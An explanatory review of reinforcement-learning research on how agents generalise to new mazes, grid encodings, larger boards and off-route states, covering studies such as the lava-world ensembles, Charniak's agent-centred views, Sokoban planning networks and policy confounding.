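To test how much the networks could memorise, Zhang and colleagues randomised the rewards. Each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, and the reversals stayed the same whenever that maze came up again, so an agent could score well only by remembering individual mazes. Convolutional agents trained on 1,000 mazes still scored 2.0 in those mazes, but about −0.1 in new ones. With 10,000 training mazes, they began to run out of capacity, and their training score fell to 1.2.

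Zhang and colleagues also tested whether common ways of adding randomness would reveal this memorisation. They put the agents back in their training mazes but started them in random cells, or made the environment repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. Agents that failed in new mazes still scored well in these tests. This seems to contradict the Amidar study, where moving the player was among the most harmful changes.

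The two tests differ in whether the agent could have reached the new state by playing. An agent can reach a different cell in the same maze, and it probably passed through that cell early in training. In Amidar, a player normally reaches a distant tile after covering some segments, by which time the enemies have moved. Witty and colleagues put the player there with no segments covered and the enemies in their starting positions, a combination that no policy could produce. This difference may explain the different results, but the games and learning methods also differ, and neither study tested the explanation.

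*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap between training and test scores even when the agent trained on 20,000 mazes. The mazes were up to 25 cells wide and the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch around it, so it had to remember where it had been. It could move only into empty cells, which rules out wall collisions as the cause of the gap.

### Learning to avoid a danger from few examples

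Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied agents trained on between one and ten thousand maps. They asked whether an agent that fails on a new map at least avoids dangers it has met before. Their five-by-five grids each contained one lava cell and one goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, stepping on the lava gave −1, and timing out after 50 steps gave 0. They counted a timeout as an acceptable failure and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe.

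A DQN that performed perfectly in training still walked into lava on new maps, even after training on 1,000 maps. In one version of the task the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it uncovered the map as it moved. Seeing the whole map helped agents reach the goal more often, but it made little difference to how often they hit the lava. Agents in lava world also failed to avoid danger they could see.

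Two changes significantly reduced the number of catastrophes. One was to average the Q-values of nine separately trained networks. In one example, stepping left into the lava had the highest Q-value in a single network but not in the average of all nine. The other was a *blocker*, a second network trained to predict whether an action would lead straight into lava. If the predicted probability was above a threshold, the blocker rejected the action and the agent tried its next-best one. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended. With more than 100 training maps, the blocker also lowered the share of maps that the agent solved, perhaps because it rejected safe moves.

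The success of averaging suggests that many of the fatal moves came from errors peculiar to one network, which fits the theory.

Averaging helped much less in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Combining five PPO agents did not significantly reduce falls into lava. In the grid, a fatal move takes effect at once, but in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after jumping and cannot change course in the air. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this delay explains the difference. A blog post by OATML, their research group at Oxford, adds that combining agents step by step can produce an incoherent series of moves. When the agents had trained on only 10 levels, disagreement between their five critics still helped to predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less over longer periods or after training on more levels.

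### Tests from 2026

Newer agents still fail tests of this kind. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compares navigation agents trained on different types of computer-generated map. An agent trained on maps with scattered obstacles and no walls crashed in 96.7% of its runs through mazes and almost never ran out of time. It still drove straight at the goal, which had been enough on open maps, instead of steering around the walls.

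This comes closer than most studies to testing unfamiliar walls, though mazes also differ from open maps in other ways. Another agent, trained in corridors that met at irregular angles, crashed in 29.0% of its maze runs, which suggests that experience with walls of a different shape helps considerably. An agent trained on all the map types succeeded at least 76% of the time on each.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models in lava world. The models received the grid as text and a list of possible moves, with no explanation of the goal. The highest possible score is about 40. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −6.5, GPT-5-mini −34.1, GPT-4.1-mini −34.9 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct −54.7. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2017, because episodes in this test lasted at most 50 steps. All four models date from 2025, so the results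 don't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

A more important difference from the original test is that the models had not first learned a route on the unshifted map, so a memorised route can't explain their failures. They had not trained on a grid where the danger was water either, but they scored close to the maximum on it. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on lava world with reinforcement learning, the models did well in both training and validation. The task is therefore learnable, but this doesn't show that a model trained on one map would cope with another.

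GPT-5-mini's written reasoning gives a clue to what went wrong. It correctly identified the lava cells and in some episodes walked around them to the goal. In one failed episode, it moved up because it thought it was lined up with the gap, when it was directly below a lava cell.

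## How the grid is shown to the agent: wall collisions, loops and larger grids

Much simpler agents than GPT-5-mini also misjudge where they are on a map. An agent shown as one symbol among many on a map has to work out where it is relative to the walls and the goal. Depending on how the map enters the network, the agent can learn to do this once for the whole grid or separately in every cell. Charniak presented the same small grid to agents in several ways, and depending on the presentation, the results ranged from failing most tests to passing nearly all of them.

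### A room with a new goal

The outer cells of the 7 by 7 grid were walls, and the 25 cells inside were open. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 100 moves. Each pair of start and goal cells was one training or test instance. Charniak trained agents on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 instances and tested them on ten others. The test goals were all in cells that had never held the goal in training, so every test state was unreachable during training. Charniak repeated the procedure 20 times with fresh instances and averaged the results.

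The network had a single layer of weights. Its input listed what was in each of the 49 cells (space, wall, agent or goal), and its output was a score for each of the four moves.

When the agent always took the action with the highest Q-value, it finished only 5–9% of its test games. Training on more instances made no clear difference. In virtually every test, the agent ended up in an endless loop. In one example, moving up had the highest Q-value in one cell and moving down had the highest in the cell above, so the agent moved back and forth between them.

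Charniak's explanation is that the agent largely ignored the goal. Moving the goal changes very little of the input, so the training inputs most similar to a test input are those with the agent in the same cell, wherever the goal was. An agent trained with the goal in one cell will therefore tend to head for that cell even after the goal has moved. This would be goal misgeneralisation, even if the agent then got stuck there because reaching that cell used to end the episode and it had never learned what to do next. Charniak reports how many games the agents finished but not where they looped, so the results can't distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a capability failure.

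Charniak then trained the same network with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and the agent finished 18–28% of its test games. Charniak concludes that policy-gradient methods cope better with new states than Q-learning does. But the REINFORCE agent also sampled its moves, while the Q-learning agent always took the best-scoring one. In a side experiment, Q-learning agents that chose their moves partly at random also did much better. Charniak set this result aside because the agents behaved oddly in ways that were hard to diagnose. Some of REINFORCE's advantage probably came from randomness, which frees an agent from loops.

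Even 28% is a bad result for this room, because an agent that moved at random would need about 56 moves on average to find the goal and so would finish most games within the 100-move limit. Training had made the agents worse than chance when the goal was somewhere new, as it did with PPO in the mazes that Ghosh and colleagues used.

### The trivially wrong score

Charniak tested whether agents had at least learned the basics by measuring how much probability they gave to *trivially wrong* moves. A move is trivially wrong if the four cells next to the agent are enough to show that it can't be the best one. Moving into a wall is trivially wrong, and so is any move that doesn't enter the goal when the goal is in one of those four cells.

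The score for a state is the total probability that the policy gives to such moves. If the agent is beside the left wall, the goal is far away, and the policy moves left with a probability of 18%, the score is 18%. In a corner, the score is the sum of the probabilities of the two moves into walls. Charniak averaged these scores over all states in all games.

An untrained policy scores about 22%. The REINFORCE agents scored between 12% and 18%, so they had learned a little about walls. They made fewer obvious mistakes than a random walker would but finished fewer games, so a general tendency to bump into walls can't explain their failures. They may have headed for the wrong part of the room or got stuck in a few particular cells, which an average over all states could hide.

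### Why a lesson about one wall doesn't reach the next

Charniak uses an example to show why the agents learned so little about walls. Suppose the agent is in the third row, just to the right of the left wall. If the map's 49 cells are numbered from 0, row by row, the agent is in cell 15 and the wall beside it is cell 14. When the agent tries to move left and hits the wall, training lowers the score for "left" by changing weights, and the weight that identifies this situation is the one for "agent in cell 15".

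Two rows further down, the agent is in cell 29 and the wall beside it is cell 28. The score for "left" depends on the weight for "agent in cell 29", which the earlier collision didn't change, so the agent has to hit this wall too before it learns anything about it.

The outer walls are in the same place in every input, so the network's weights for the wall cells add the same amount to the score for "left" wherever the agent is. Lowering these weights makes the agent less likely to go left from any cell, including those where it should.

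An *agent-centred* view keeps the agent in place and shifts the map around it. Charniak used a view of 11 by 11 cells, large enough to show the whole room from any position, with blanks in the unused cells. If these 121 cells are numbered from 0, the agent is always in cell 60 and the cell directly to its left is always cell 59. When the agent hits the left wall, training can lower the weight that connects "wall in cell 59" to the score for "left". The same weight applies wherever the agent is along that wall.

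For example, suppose the four scores start out equal, so that each move has a probability of 25%, and the lesson lowers the score for "left" by 2. The policy converts scores into probabilities using exponentials, so the probability of moving left falls to e⁻² / (3 + e⁻²), or about 4%. Two rows further down, the probability is still 25% with the fixed map, but it is also about 4% with the agent-centred view, provided the whole change went into the weight for cell 59. In practice, some of the change goes into other weights, such as the one for the agent in cell 60, and further experience in open cells has to correct those.

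These are the shares of test games that the agents finished, with trivially wrong scores in brackets:

| Training instances | Q-learning, fixed map | REINFORCE, fixed map | REINFORCE, agent-centred | REINFORCE, agent-centred with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 18% (18%) | 35% (16%) | 89% (2%) |
| 2 | 5% | 20% (17%) | 62% (10%) | 91% (3%) |
| 4 | 9% | 26% (14%) | 88% (5%) | 97% (2%) |
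| 8 | 7% | 24% (13%) | 93% (3%) | 100% (0%) |
| 16 | 5% | 28% (12%) | 90% (3%) | 100% (0%) |

The agent-centred view requires learning about two and a half times as many weights as the fixed map, and it contains no extra information. Its advantage comes from presenting similar situations in the same way.

Agent-centred views often also hide distant parts of the grid, which could itself affect what an agent learns. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) examined this in a grid world where the agent had to put objects in places. A view that scrolled with the agent slowed learning but improved performance in new situations. After control experiments, the researchers attributed the improvement to the constant point of view rather than the hidden cells.

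Besides centring the view on the agent, *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) proposes turning the view so that the agent always faces the same way, and cropping it to the immediate surroundings. Cropping makes many positions look identical. In an empty room, an agent that sees only the eight cells around it can see only nine arrangements of walls: no walls, a wall on one of the four sides, or two walls meeting at one of the four corners. However, the agent can't see a goal that is further away.

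### Rotations and reflections

Even in the agent-centred view, a wall on the left and a wall on the right occupy different cells, so learning not to walk into one doesn't help with the other. Similarly, an agent whose only training goal was above it has learned nothing about a goal below it, which helps to explain why agents with one training instance finished only 35% of their tests.

Charniak closed this gap by making the network use the same weights for all four directions. One set of weights, covering a triangular quarter of the view, scores one move, and the network rotates it to score the other three. The final version also uses mirror symmetry, which halves the triangle. The weights that score moving left toward a goal on the left now also score moving down toward a goal below.

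With this change, agents that had trained on a single instance finished 89% of their tests. In the tests they finished, they took an average of 1.5 moves more than necessary, compared with 8 with the agent-centred view alone.

Symmetry also rules out shortcuts such as learning to go up and to the right just because the goal used to be there, since a network of this kind has no separate weights for "up" and "right". It must base its choice on something visible. This suits Charniak's room, where all four directions are equivalent, but would be a handicap in a world with gravity.

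Charniak also measured how strongly trained agents commit to one route. Wherever two moves were equally good, Charniak recorded the difference between their probabilities, which is 0 if the policy treats them equally and 1 if it always picks the same one. The average was between 0.70 and 0.81 for the agents with built-in symmetry. The reward favoured neither move, so the agents had narrowed their experience for no benefit. Adding a penalty on the highest move probability, and shrinking that penalty during training, lowered the average to between 0.54 and 0.67. The penalty raised test completion to 94% for agents with one training instance, but they wasted more than twice as many moves.

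It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger networks. Charniak expects that a much larger Q-learning network with much more training could learn to use the goal's position on a fixed map. Zhang and colleagues' fully connected agents likewise almost caught up with the convolutional ones when given enough training mazes. A good encoding seems to reduce how much varied training an agent needs.

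### How padding reveals the border

Although a convolutional network's filters are the same everywhere, it can often learn something specific to one place on the map because of what happens at the border of the image.

A filter that covers 3 by 3 cells extends past the edge when its centre is on a border cell. The usual solution is *zero padding*, which surrounds the image with zeros. If every cell of a five-by-five image contains a 1, a filter that adds up the nine cells it covers gives 9 in the interior, 6 along the sides and 4 in the corners. Applying the same filter again gives 81 in the centre cell, 64 in the four cells diagonally next to it and 25 in the corners. All the cells of the image were identical, but after two layers their values indicate how far each is from the border. An uneven filter can also make the left side differ from the right. For example, a filter that copies the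 value of the cell to the left gives 0 only in the first column.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether real networks contain position information. They froze the weights of two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' internal values. On new photographs, the correlation between the predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. When the extra layer received the photographs directly, the correlation was 0.01. On plain white images, which contain no clues to position, the correlations were higher, at 0.87 and 0.99.

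Islam and colleagues traced the position information to zero padding. A follow-up from the same group, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that a border of zeros two cells wide conveys more of it. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that the information remains even after each filter's output is averaged over the whole image, because different filters carry information about different positions. It also cites work by Kayhan and colleagues that connects zero padding to how well networks handle objects in places where those objects never appeared in training.

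A maze agent with a convolutional network could therefore learn a rule such as "turn right in the upper left corner", even though it applies the same filters everywhere. On a larger grid, the signal from the padding would move outwards with the border, and the middle of the grid would be further from any edge than the agent had ever been in training.

None of these studies tested a maze agent, and it is unclear whether anyone has. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical agents, one with zero padding and one with padding that doesn't mark the border, such as padding that wraps around from the opposite side. If padding matters, the two should behave differently in unfamiliar border cells but not in equally unfamiliar interior cells. The maze would have to be drawn without walls along its border, since those would show both agents where the border is.

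### When a larger grid is the same problem

Larger grids are a good test of whether an agent has learned something general. The agent that sees only the eight cells around it meets nine arrangements of walls in an empty room, whether the room has 25 cells or 2,500. If it has learned to handle all nine, it will meet no new ones in a larger room. Mustakim and Lehnert, who argue that agents must treat new situations as equivalent to known ones, formalized this idea as a theorem.

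They consider an agent that remembers what it has observed and done, and sorts these histories into a limited number of groups called *abstract states*. The agent learns the best action for each abstract state from one set of starting positions, then faces another set, which may be much further from the goal. The theorem limits how much return it can lose compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [εᵣ + (γ/2) εₚ Vmax + ε′ᵣ + (γ/2) ε′ₚ Vmax]

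The errors εᵣ and εₚ measure how badly the abstract states describe the rewards and movements of the real task. They are large if the agent groups situations that need to be kept apart. The errors ε′ᵣ and ε′ₚ measure how much the rewards and movements between abstract states differ between training and testing. Vmax is the highest possible value. The sum covers two policies, the best one and the agent's own, and weights each error by how often it occurs under that policy during the test.

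The loss is therefore small if the grouping works well in the test and each group means the same thing there as it did in training. The number of cells doesn't appear in the formula. But the limit is loose. With γ = 0.9, an average error of 0.11 in the movements, on a scale from 0 to 2, raises the limit to the worst possible loss.

Training is more likely to cover every abstract state when there are fewer of them, but an agent with too few must treat different situations alike. Under some further assumptions, Mustakim and Lehnert derive a term for abstract states that training missed, which grows as (N − 1)/(T + N − 1) for N abstract states and T training steps. With 100 training steps, the term is 0.09 for 11 abstract states and 0.5 for 101.

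A version of the children's game of hot and cold illustrates this trade-off. An agent on an endless grid looks for a goal, and after each move it learns only whether it got warmer or colder. In training it started within three steps of the goal, and in one test it started 50 steps away. The abstract state was a record of the agent's most recent moves and observations. The agent did best when the record covered four steps. With one or two steps, it couldn't work out the direction of the goal. With more than four, the records became so specific that many in the test had never come up in training, and the agent moved at random when it met one of these. As the starting distance grew, the agent made more mistakes, but not proportionally more.

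In another example, the agent starts in a corridor, sees a sign pointing left or right towards the goal, and then sees nothing until it arrives. An agent that remembers only the sign reaches the goal from any distance, while one that matches its entire history against training behaves at random once an episode runs longer than any in training. If every training episode had started on the same side of the goal, even the first agent would fail from the other side, because it would never have seen the other sign.

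These examples show that the right grouping can make a larger task easy, but they don't show that an agent would find that grouping. Mustakim and Lehnert chose the groupings themselves and computed the hot-and-cold policy by going through every possible case, so no agent learned by trial and error. Their grid is also endless, so it has no border to run into.

### Trained agents on larger boards

Experiments with agents that did learn by trial and error give mixed results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) to play Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. In the best setting, the model solved 33.6% of ordinary levels and 31.6% of levels with different symbols, but only 6.6% of larger ones. In a separate comparison,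 it solved 2.3% of the larger levels when it wrote out its reasoning and 2.7% when it didn't, a difference of one level out of 256.

The model apparently handled new symbols but not larger levels. However, larger levels are also harder and take more moves, and Wang and colleagues stopped every episode after five turns. Separating these effects would require training the same model on the larger levels and measuring how well it does there, which is how Witty and colleagues checked the difficulty of their altered Amidar boards.

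Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Without Fading Out*, had much more success with an agent that plans drone missions. Its input is a graph in which each grid cell is a node connected only to its direct neighbours. On a 20-by-20 grid this gives about 1,600 connections, compared with almost 160,000 if every cell were connected to every other. Each node also contains its distance and direction to the goal, so the input describes positions relative to the goal, much as Charniak's view describes them relative to the agent. Without this information, the agent struggled to learn even on 10-by-10 grids.

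Jeon and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on grids that grew from 5-by-5 to 15-by-15 as it succeeded. They then tested it on 25-by-25 grids in missions where the drone had to scan several targets. It solved over 90% of these missions, although a conventional planning program was slightly faster.

In the 25-by-25 tests, the trained policy guided a search program that compared possible routes before choosing one. Such a program can abandon a bad route, while a policy acting alone might loop forever. The tests therefore don't show that the policy could have found its way by itself. The agent could also choose only from legal moves, so it could never hit the border.

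### A Sokoban network on oversized boards

The most detailed evidence about larger grids comes from another Sokoban agent, a convolutional network with a memory. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained it on 900,000 levels of 10 by 10 cells, each with four boxes and walls in all the outermost cells.

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how it plans. For each direction, the network has internal maps of the board that mark the squares from which it plans to push a box that way. Its filters extend these marks into paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, the value there becomes negative. The negative value spreads back along the path and erases it, which makes room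 for another route.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 level by forcing the values at certain wall squares to be positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. Because it applies the same filters at every square, the network, like Charniak's agent-centred one, doesn't have to learn about each wall separately. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found similar plans in another Sokoban network, which used zero padding. They could read the plan for a square from the network's values at that square alone almost as accurately as from the three-by-three block centred on it.

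In the two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues, the network's input included the walls drawn along the border and an extra input that was 1 along the border and 0 everywhere else. Its success therefore doesn't show that an agent could locate the border from the walls alone.

Some of this network's loops were apparently useful because they gave it time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made it wait for six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these replaced many of the circles with waiting. The network can leave such a loop because its memory changes even when its position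 doesn't, whereas Charniak's Q-learning agent made the same choice every time it returned to a cell. But if the network had made a level impossible to solve, it went round in circles until time ran out.

To run the network on larger boards, the researchers had to replace its last part, which accepted only 10-by-10 inputs. The replacement chose the same move as the original about 78% of the time on levels of medium difficulty. They then tried the network on a collection of levels made by people, without any further training:

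| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 cells in both dimensions | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 cells in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| More than 10 cells in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of its training levels. The drop from 45% to 13% can't be attributed to size alone, because larger levels often also have more boxes and need longer solutions.

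A simpler test removed most of these complications. The researchers built levels with a single long zigzag path, which are easy to solve but take many moves. The network solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on boards of 16 by 16 or larger, however much time it had to compute.

The 2025 study fixed this without further training. The researchers suspected that the filters that extend a path were too weak to hold a very long one together, so they multiplied those filters' weights by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels on boards up to 25 by 25, and with a factor of 1.4 it solved a 40 by 40 level. The longer walls and more distant borders were still there, so the network had failed because of the length of the path, which it could already extend one square at a time.

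## Pushing agents off their usual route

An agent can also fail in the maze it trained on, with its size and goal position unchanged, if something pushes it off its usual route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) argue in *Bad Habits* that always following the same route can cause such failures. Some of the information the agent needed early in training no longer makes a difference on that route, so its network may stop using it. They call this *policy confounding*.

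### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent always sees its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start, in the first cell. Its input includes its recent observations, so the signal is still available later on. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step.

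Early in training, the agent wanders and can be in any cell after either signal, so it needs to know both its location and the signal. Later it settles on a route to each goal. Suppose it takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, and the two paths share no cells after the start. It is then on the upper path only after a green signal, so the rule "on the upper path, go to the green goal" always works, and the agent can use its location in place of the signal.

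Suau and colleagues tested this by putting a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one and vice versa. After a green signal, for example, the agent goes up, moves right and slides down. If it still uses the signal, it goes to the green goal and earns 1, but if it uses only its location, it goes to the purple goal and gets −1. The same happens in reverse after a purple signal, so an agent that relies only on its location is wrong every time, whereas guessing would be right half the time.

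The ice changes how the agent moves, but it puts the agent in situations that were possible in the original maze. The agent could have walked from one path to the other by itself, and it probably did so while exploring, so these states are off-policy but reachable. Suau and colleagues use the term *out-of-trajectory generalisation* for the ability to act well in the same environment after something forces the agent off its usual route.

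An agent that walks efficiently to the wrong goal fits the description of goal misgeneralisation. But in their experiments, Langosco and colleagues arranged for a proxy goal to coincide with the reward. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent creates the false correlation itself by settling on one shortest route to each goal when others exist. An agent that kept varying its route would not create this correlation.

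### A formal definition

Suau and colleagues define a *state representation*, Φ, as a rule that keeps some of the variables in a state and drops the rest. In the Frozen T-Maze, the full state is the history of everything the agent has observed and done. One possible Φ keeps only the current location.

A representation is *Markov* if what it keeps is enough to predict the reward and the next representation. For every state s and action a,

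R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

In the Frozen T-Maze, the current location and the initial signal are enough to form a Markov representation. This representation is *minimal* because removing either variable makes it non-Markov.

A representation is *π-Markov*, or Markov relative to a policy π, if the two equations hold in the states that π visits and for the actions it takes there. This is much easier to satisfy than the ordinary Markov condition. For a policy that never leaves the first cell, a representation that keeps no information is π-Markov, since nothing changes. For the agent with two separate paths, the location alone is enough from the second cell onwards.

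The definition of policy confounding uses the *do-operator* from the study of cause and effect, which distinguishes setting a variable from merely observing it. R^π(Φ(s), a) is the reward for action a when the agent has followed π to a state with the representation Φ(s). R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) is the reward when an experimenter places the agent in any state with that representation, whether or not π ever visits it. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

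R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the probabilities of the next representation differ in the same way. When the agent arrives at the green goal by its usual route, the reward is always 1. When an experimenter places it there regardless of the signal, the reward can be 1 or −1.

Their Theorem 1 states that if a policy lets an agent manage with fewer variables than a minimal representation contains, the policy confounds the smaller representation. The proof is by contradiction. If the policy did not confound the smaller representation, that representation's predictions would hold in every state, visited or not, so it would be Markov. But by definition, no representation with fewer variables than a minimal one is Markov.

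The theorem shows that a shortcut exists and is unreliable off the route, but not that a network will learn it. An agent with a lookup table can't drop a variable, because it has a separate entry for every history.

A shortcut can also rely on a variable that has nothing to do with the task, such as a clock. On the five-by-five grid, an agent that always starts in the same corner can go up for the first four steps and right for the next four without using its position. If something pushes it down one cell after its second move, it turns right one row too low and ends in the cell below the goal, at a time step that never occurred in training. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which video game agents relied on the game timer or on background clouds. The Amidar agent's dependence on the displayed score fits this pattern.

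### Competence that rises and then falls

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in the Frozen T-Maze and two other small grids, with ten random seeds each. During training, they regularly tested the agents in both the normal grid and an altered version.

*Key2Door* is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent must fetch the key and then open the door, but it sees only its location, so it has to remember whether it has passed the key. In training it starts at the end with the key, and once it has learned the best route, it always has the key when it nears the door. In the test it starts next to the door without the key.

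*Diversion* has two rows and seven columns, and the agent's usual route stays in the top row. The agent sees its row and column at every step, so it doesn't need to remember anything. But the row never changes on the usual route, so the agent can ignore it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

In all three grids, PPO's return in the altered version first rose along with its return in the normal version, then fell as the agent committed to one route.

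The agents had learned what to do off the route and then lost that ability. If they had never learned it, their off-route scores would have stayed low throughout training. The PPO agents that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 50 mazes also got worse during training, but on mazes they had never seen. An agent with a lookup table wouldn't lose ability in this way.

The DQN agents continued to perform optimally in both versions of each grid long after they had settled on a route. DQN stores past experiences in a *replay buffer*, which discards the oldest ones when it is full. These agents started by moving at random and stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. A buffer of 100,000 experiences still contains all of that exploration at step 100,000. A buffer of 10,000 contains none of it after step 30,000, and DQN's return on the ice also declined with a buffer of this size. PPO collected only 128 steps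 of new experience between updates.

Making some moves at random is another way to keep the training data varied. A DQN agent with the small buffer maintained its performance on the ice if it kept making 10% of its moves at random. PPO did too when random moves replaced 20% of its actions. The same noise helped PPO in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

Figures from a later version of Key2Door suggest why. When the agent chooses the best move half the time, it lacks the key on 17% of its visits to the cell next to the door. When it chooses the best move 90% of the time, it almost never arrives there without the key. With two possible moves, replacing 20% of the agent's moves with random ones would produce roughly that 90% rate. The agent would have to make a series of wrong moves to reach the door without the key, whereas one random move at the start of the Frozen T-Maze can send it along the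 other path.

### Did the network simply forget?

A simpler possible explanation for the rise and fall is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned about situations that no longer appear in their training data.

Agents can forget what they learned about situations they no longer encounter, a problem already familiar in reinforcement learning. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes DQN agents that learn to avoid a disaster and later return to it, because the replay buffer no longer contains any examples. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, since the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the examples. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that after an agent had mastered the video game Pong, its probability of making a catastrophic move continued to vary between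 one in a billion and three in ten. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) suggests that an agent that has learned to balance a pole may overwrite what it knew about badly tilted poles.

Forgetting would also cause off-route performance to decline late in training, and a large buffer would also protect against that decline, so these results can't rule out forgetting. Suau and colleagues themselves write that an agent may "forget" that a variable mattered under its earlier policies.

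Their best evidence for a more specific claim comes from the PPO networks in the Frozen T-Maze. For each cell, they gave a network the same recent observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the colour had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell, just before the goals. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Over the same period, the colour's effect in the first cell grew.

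An agent that takes the upper path passes through the top right cell whenever the signal is green, so it has not forgotten the cell. It still uses the signal to choose a path, but has stopped using it where its route makes the signal redundant. Policy confounding predicts this pattern, while forgetting alone gives no particular reason to expect it.

The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The settled agent never meets a purple signal in the top right cell, so the network may have forgotten how to respond to that combination. The two explanations are also compatible. The network may lose the information through forgetting, while policy confounding explains which information it loses and why the training reward doesn't restore it.

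A maze in which both routes share a corridor would be a useful control. The agent could settle into routes that are just as narrow, but it would still need the signal in the shared corridor and at the junction where the routes split. If its response to the signal weakened there anyway, that would be evidence for forgetting. None of the three grids allows this comparison.

### Two cells that a network treats as one

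A settled policy may also prevent an agent from ever becoming competent. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, built a maze to show this. Shortly after the start, the agent is sent at random into an upper corridor (80% probability) or a lower one (20%). Each step to the right earns a reward of 1. In the last cell of either corridor, the agent can move right again, earning another 1, or move up, earning about 5.3 in the upper corridor and about −47 in the lower one.

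The agent receives an image of the maze that shows which corridor it is in. But as long as it always moves right, both corridors give the same reward, so it gains nothing by telling them apart. If its network treats the last cells of the two corridors as one, moving up has an average reward of about −5.3, and the agent will keep moving right.

PPO's network treated the two cells as one, and the agent's return settled at about 4.8. An alternative method, DeepSPI, also trains the network to predict rewards and next states, and discourages abrupt changes in the policy. It distinguished the two cells and reached a return of about 8. Both figures are medians of ten runs.

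Unfamiliar states can't explain PPO's result, because the agent entered the lower corridor in a fifth of its episodes. However, Delgrange and colleagues limited both networks to 256 internal states, which may have made PPO more likely to merge the two cells.

### Why the advantage function matters

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, looked for the source of PPO's habits in the number that scales each update. In the policy gradient theorem, that number is the action value, Q. Many methods, including PPO, use the *advantage* instead:

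A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Subtracting V doesn't change the exact gradient, but it can make a large difference to the estimates agents compute from small batches of experience.

Suppose the network's representation keeps only the agent's location. It then gives the same value, V(Φ(s)), to all states with that location. This value is an average of Q over every combination of state and action that shares the representation, weighted by how often each occurs. Let p be the share of one particular combination and Q̃ the average over all the others. Then

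V(Φ(s)) = pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̃

Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The factor 1 − p leaves a rare combination's advantage nearly unchanged but shrinks it as the combination becomes more common, so something the agent does all the time has little effect on the network.

Suau illustrates this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Opening the door with the key earns 1, and reaching it without the key earns 0. These are the values of moving right from the cell next to the door, for a network that uses only location:

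| Situation | Q-value | Advantage, random policy | Advantage, policy that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

Each time an agent trained on Q-values opens the door, it becomes more likely to move right. When it moves right without the key, the Q-value is 0, so the mistake produces no update. If the agent trains on advantages instead, routine successes have almost no effect, while the rare mistake causes a large correction.

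The experiments support this analysis. Across ten seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages performed well in both the normal and altered versions of all three grids, while those trained on Q-values performed poorly in the altered versions. REINFORCE agents gave similar results.

The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments developed habits even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau hypothesises that this happened because most implementations of PPO *normalise* the advantages, shifting and rescaling them so that every batch has the same average and spread. For example, in ten visits to the cell next to the door, all with the key, the agent might move right nine times and left once. Under the 90% policy, the advantages are 0.006 for moving right and −0.044 for moving left. Normalising them raises the advantage of moving right to about 0.33, so the habitual move regains much of its influence.

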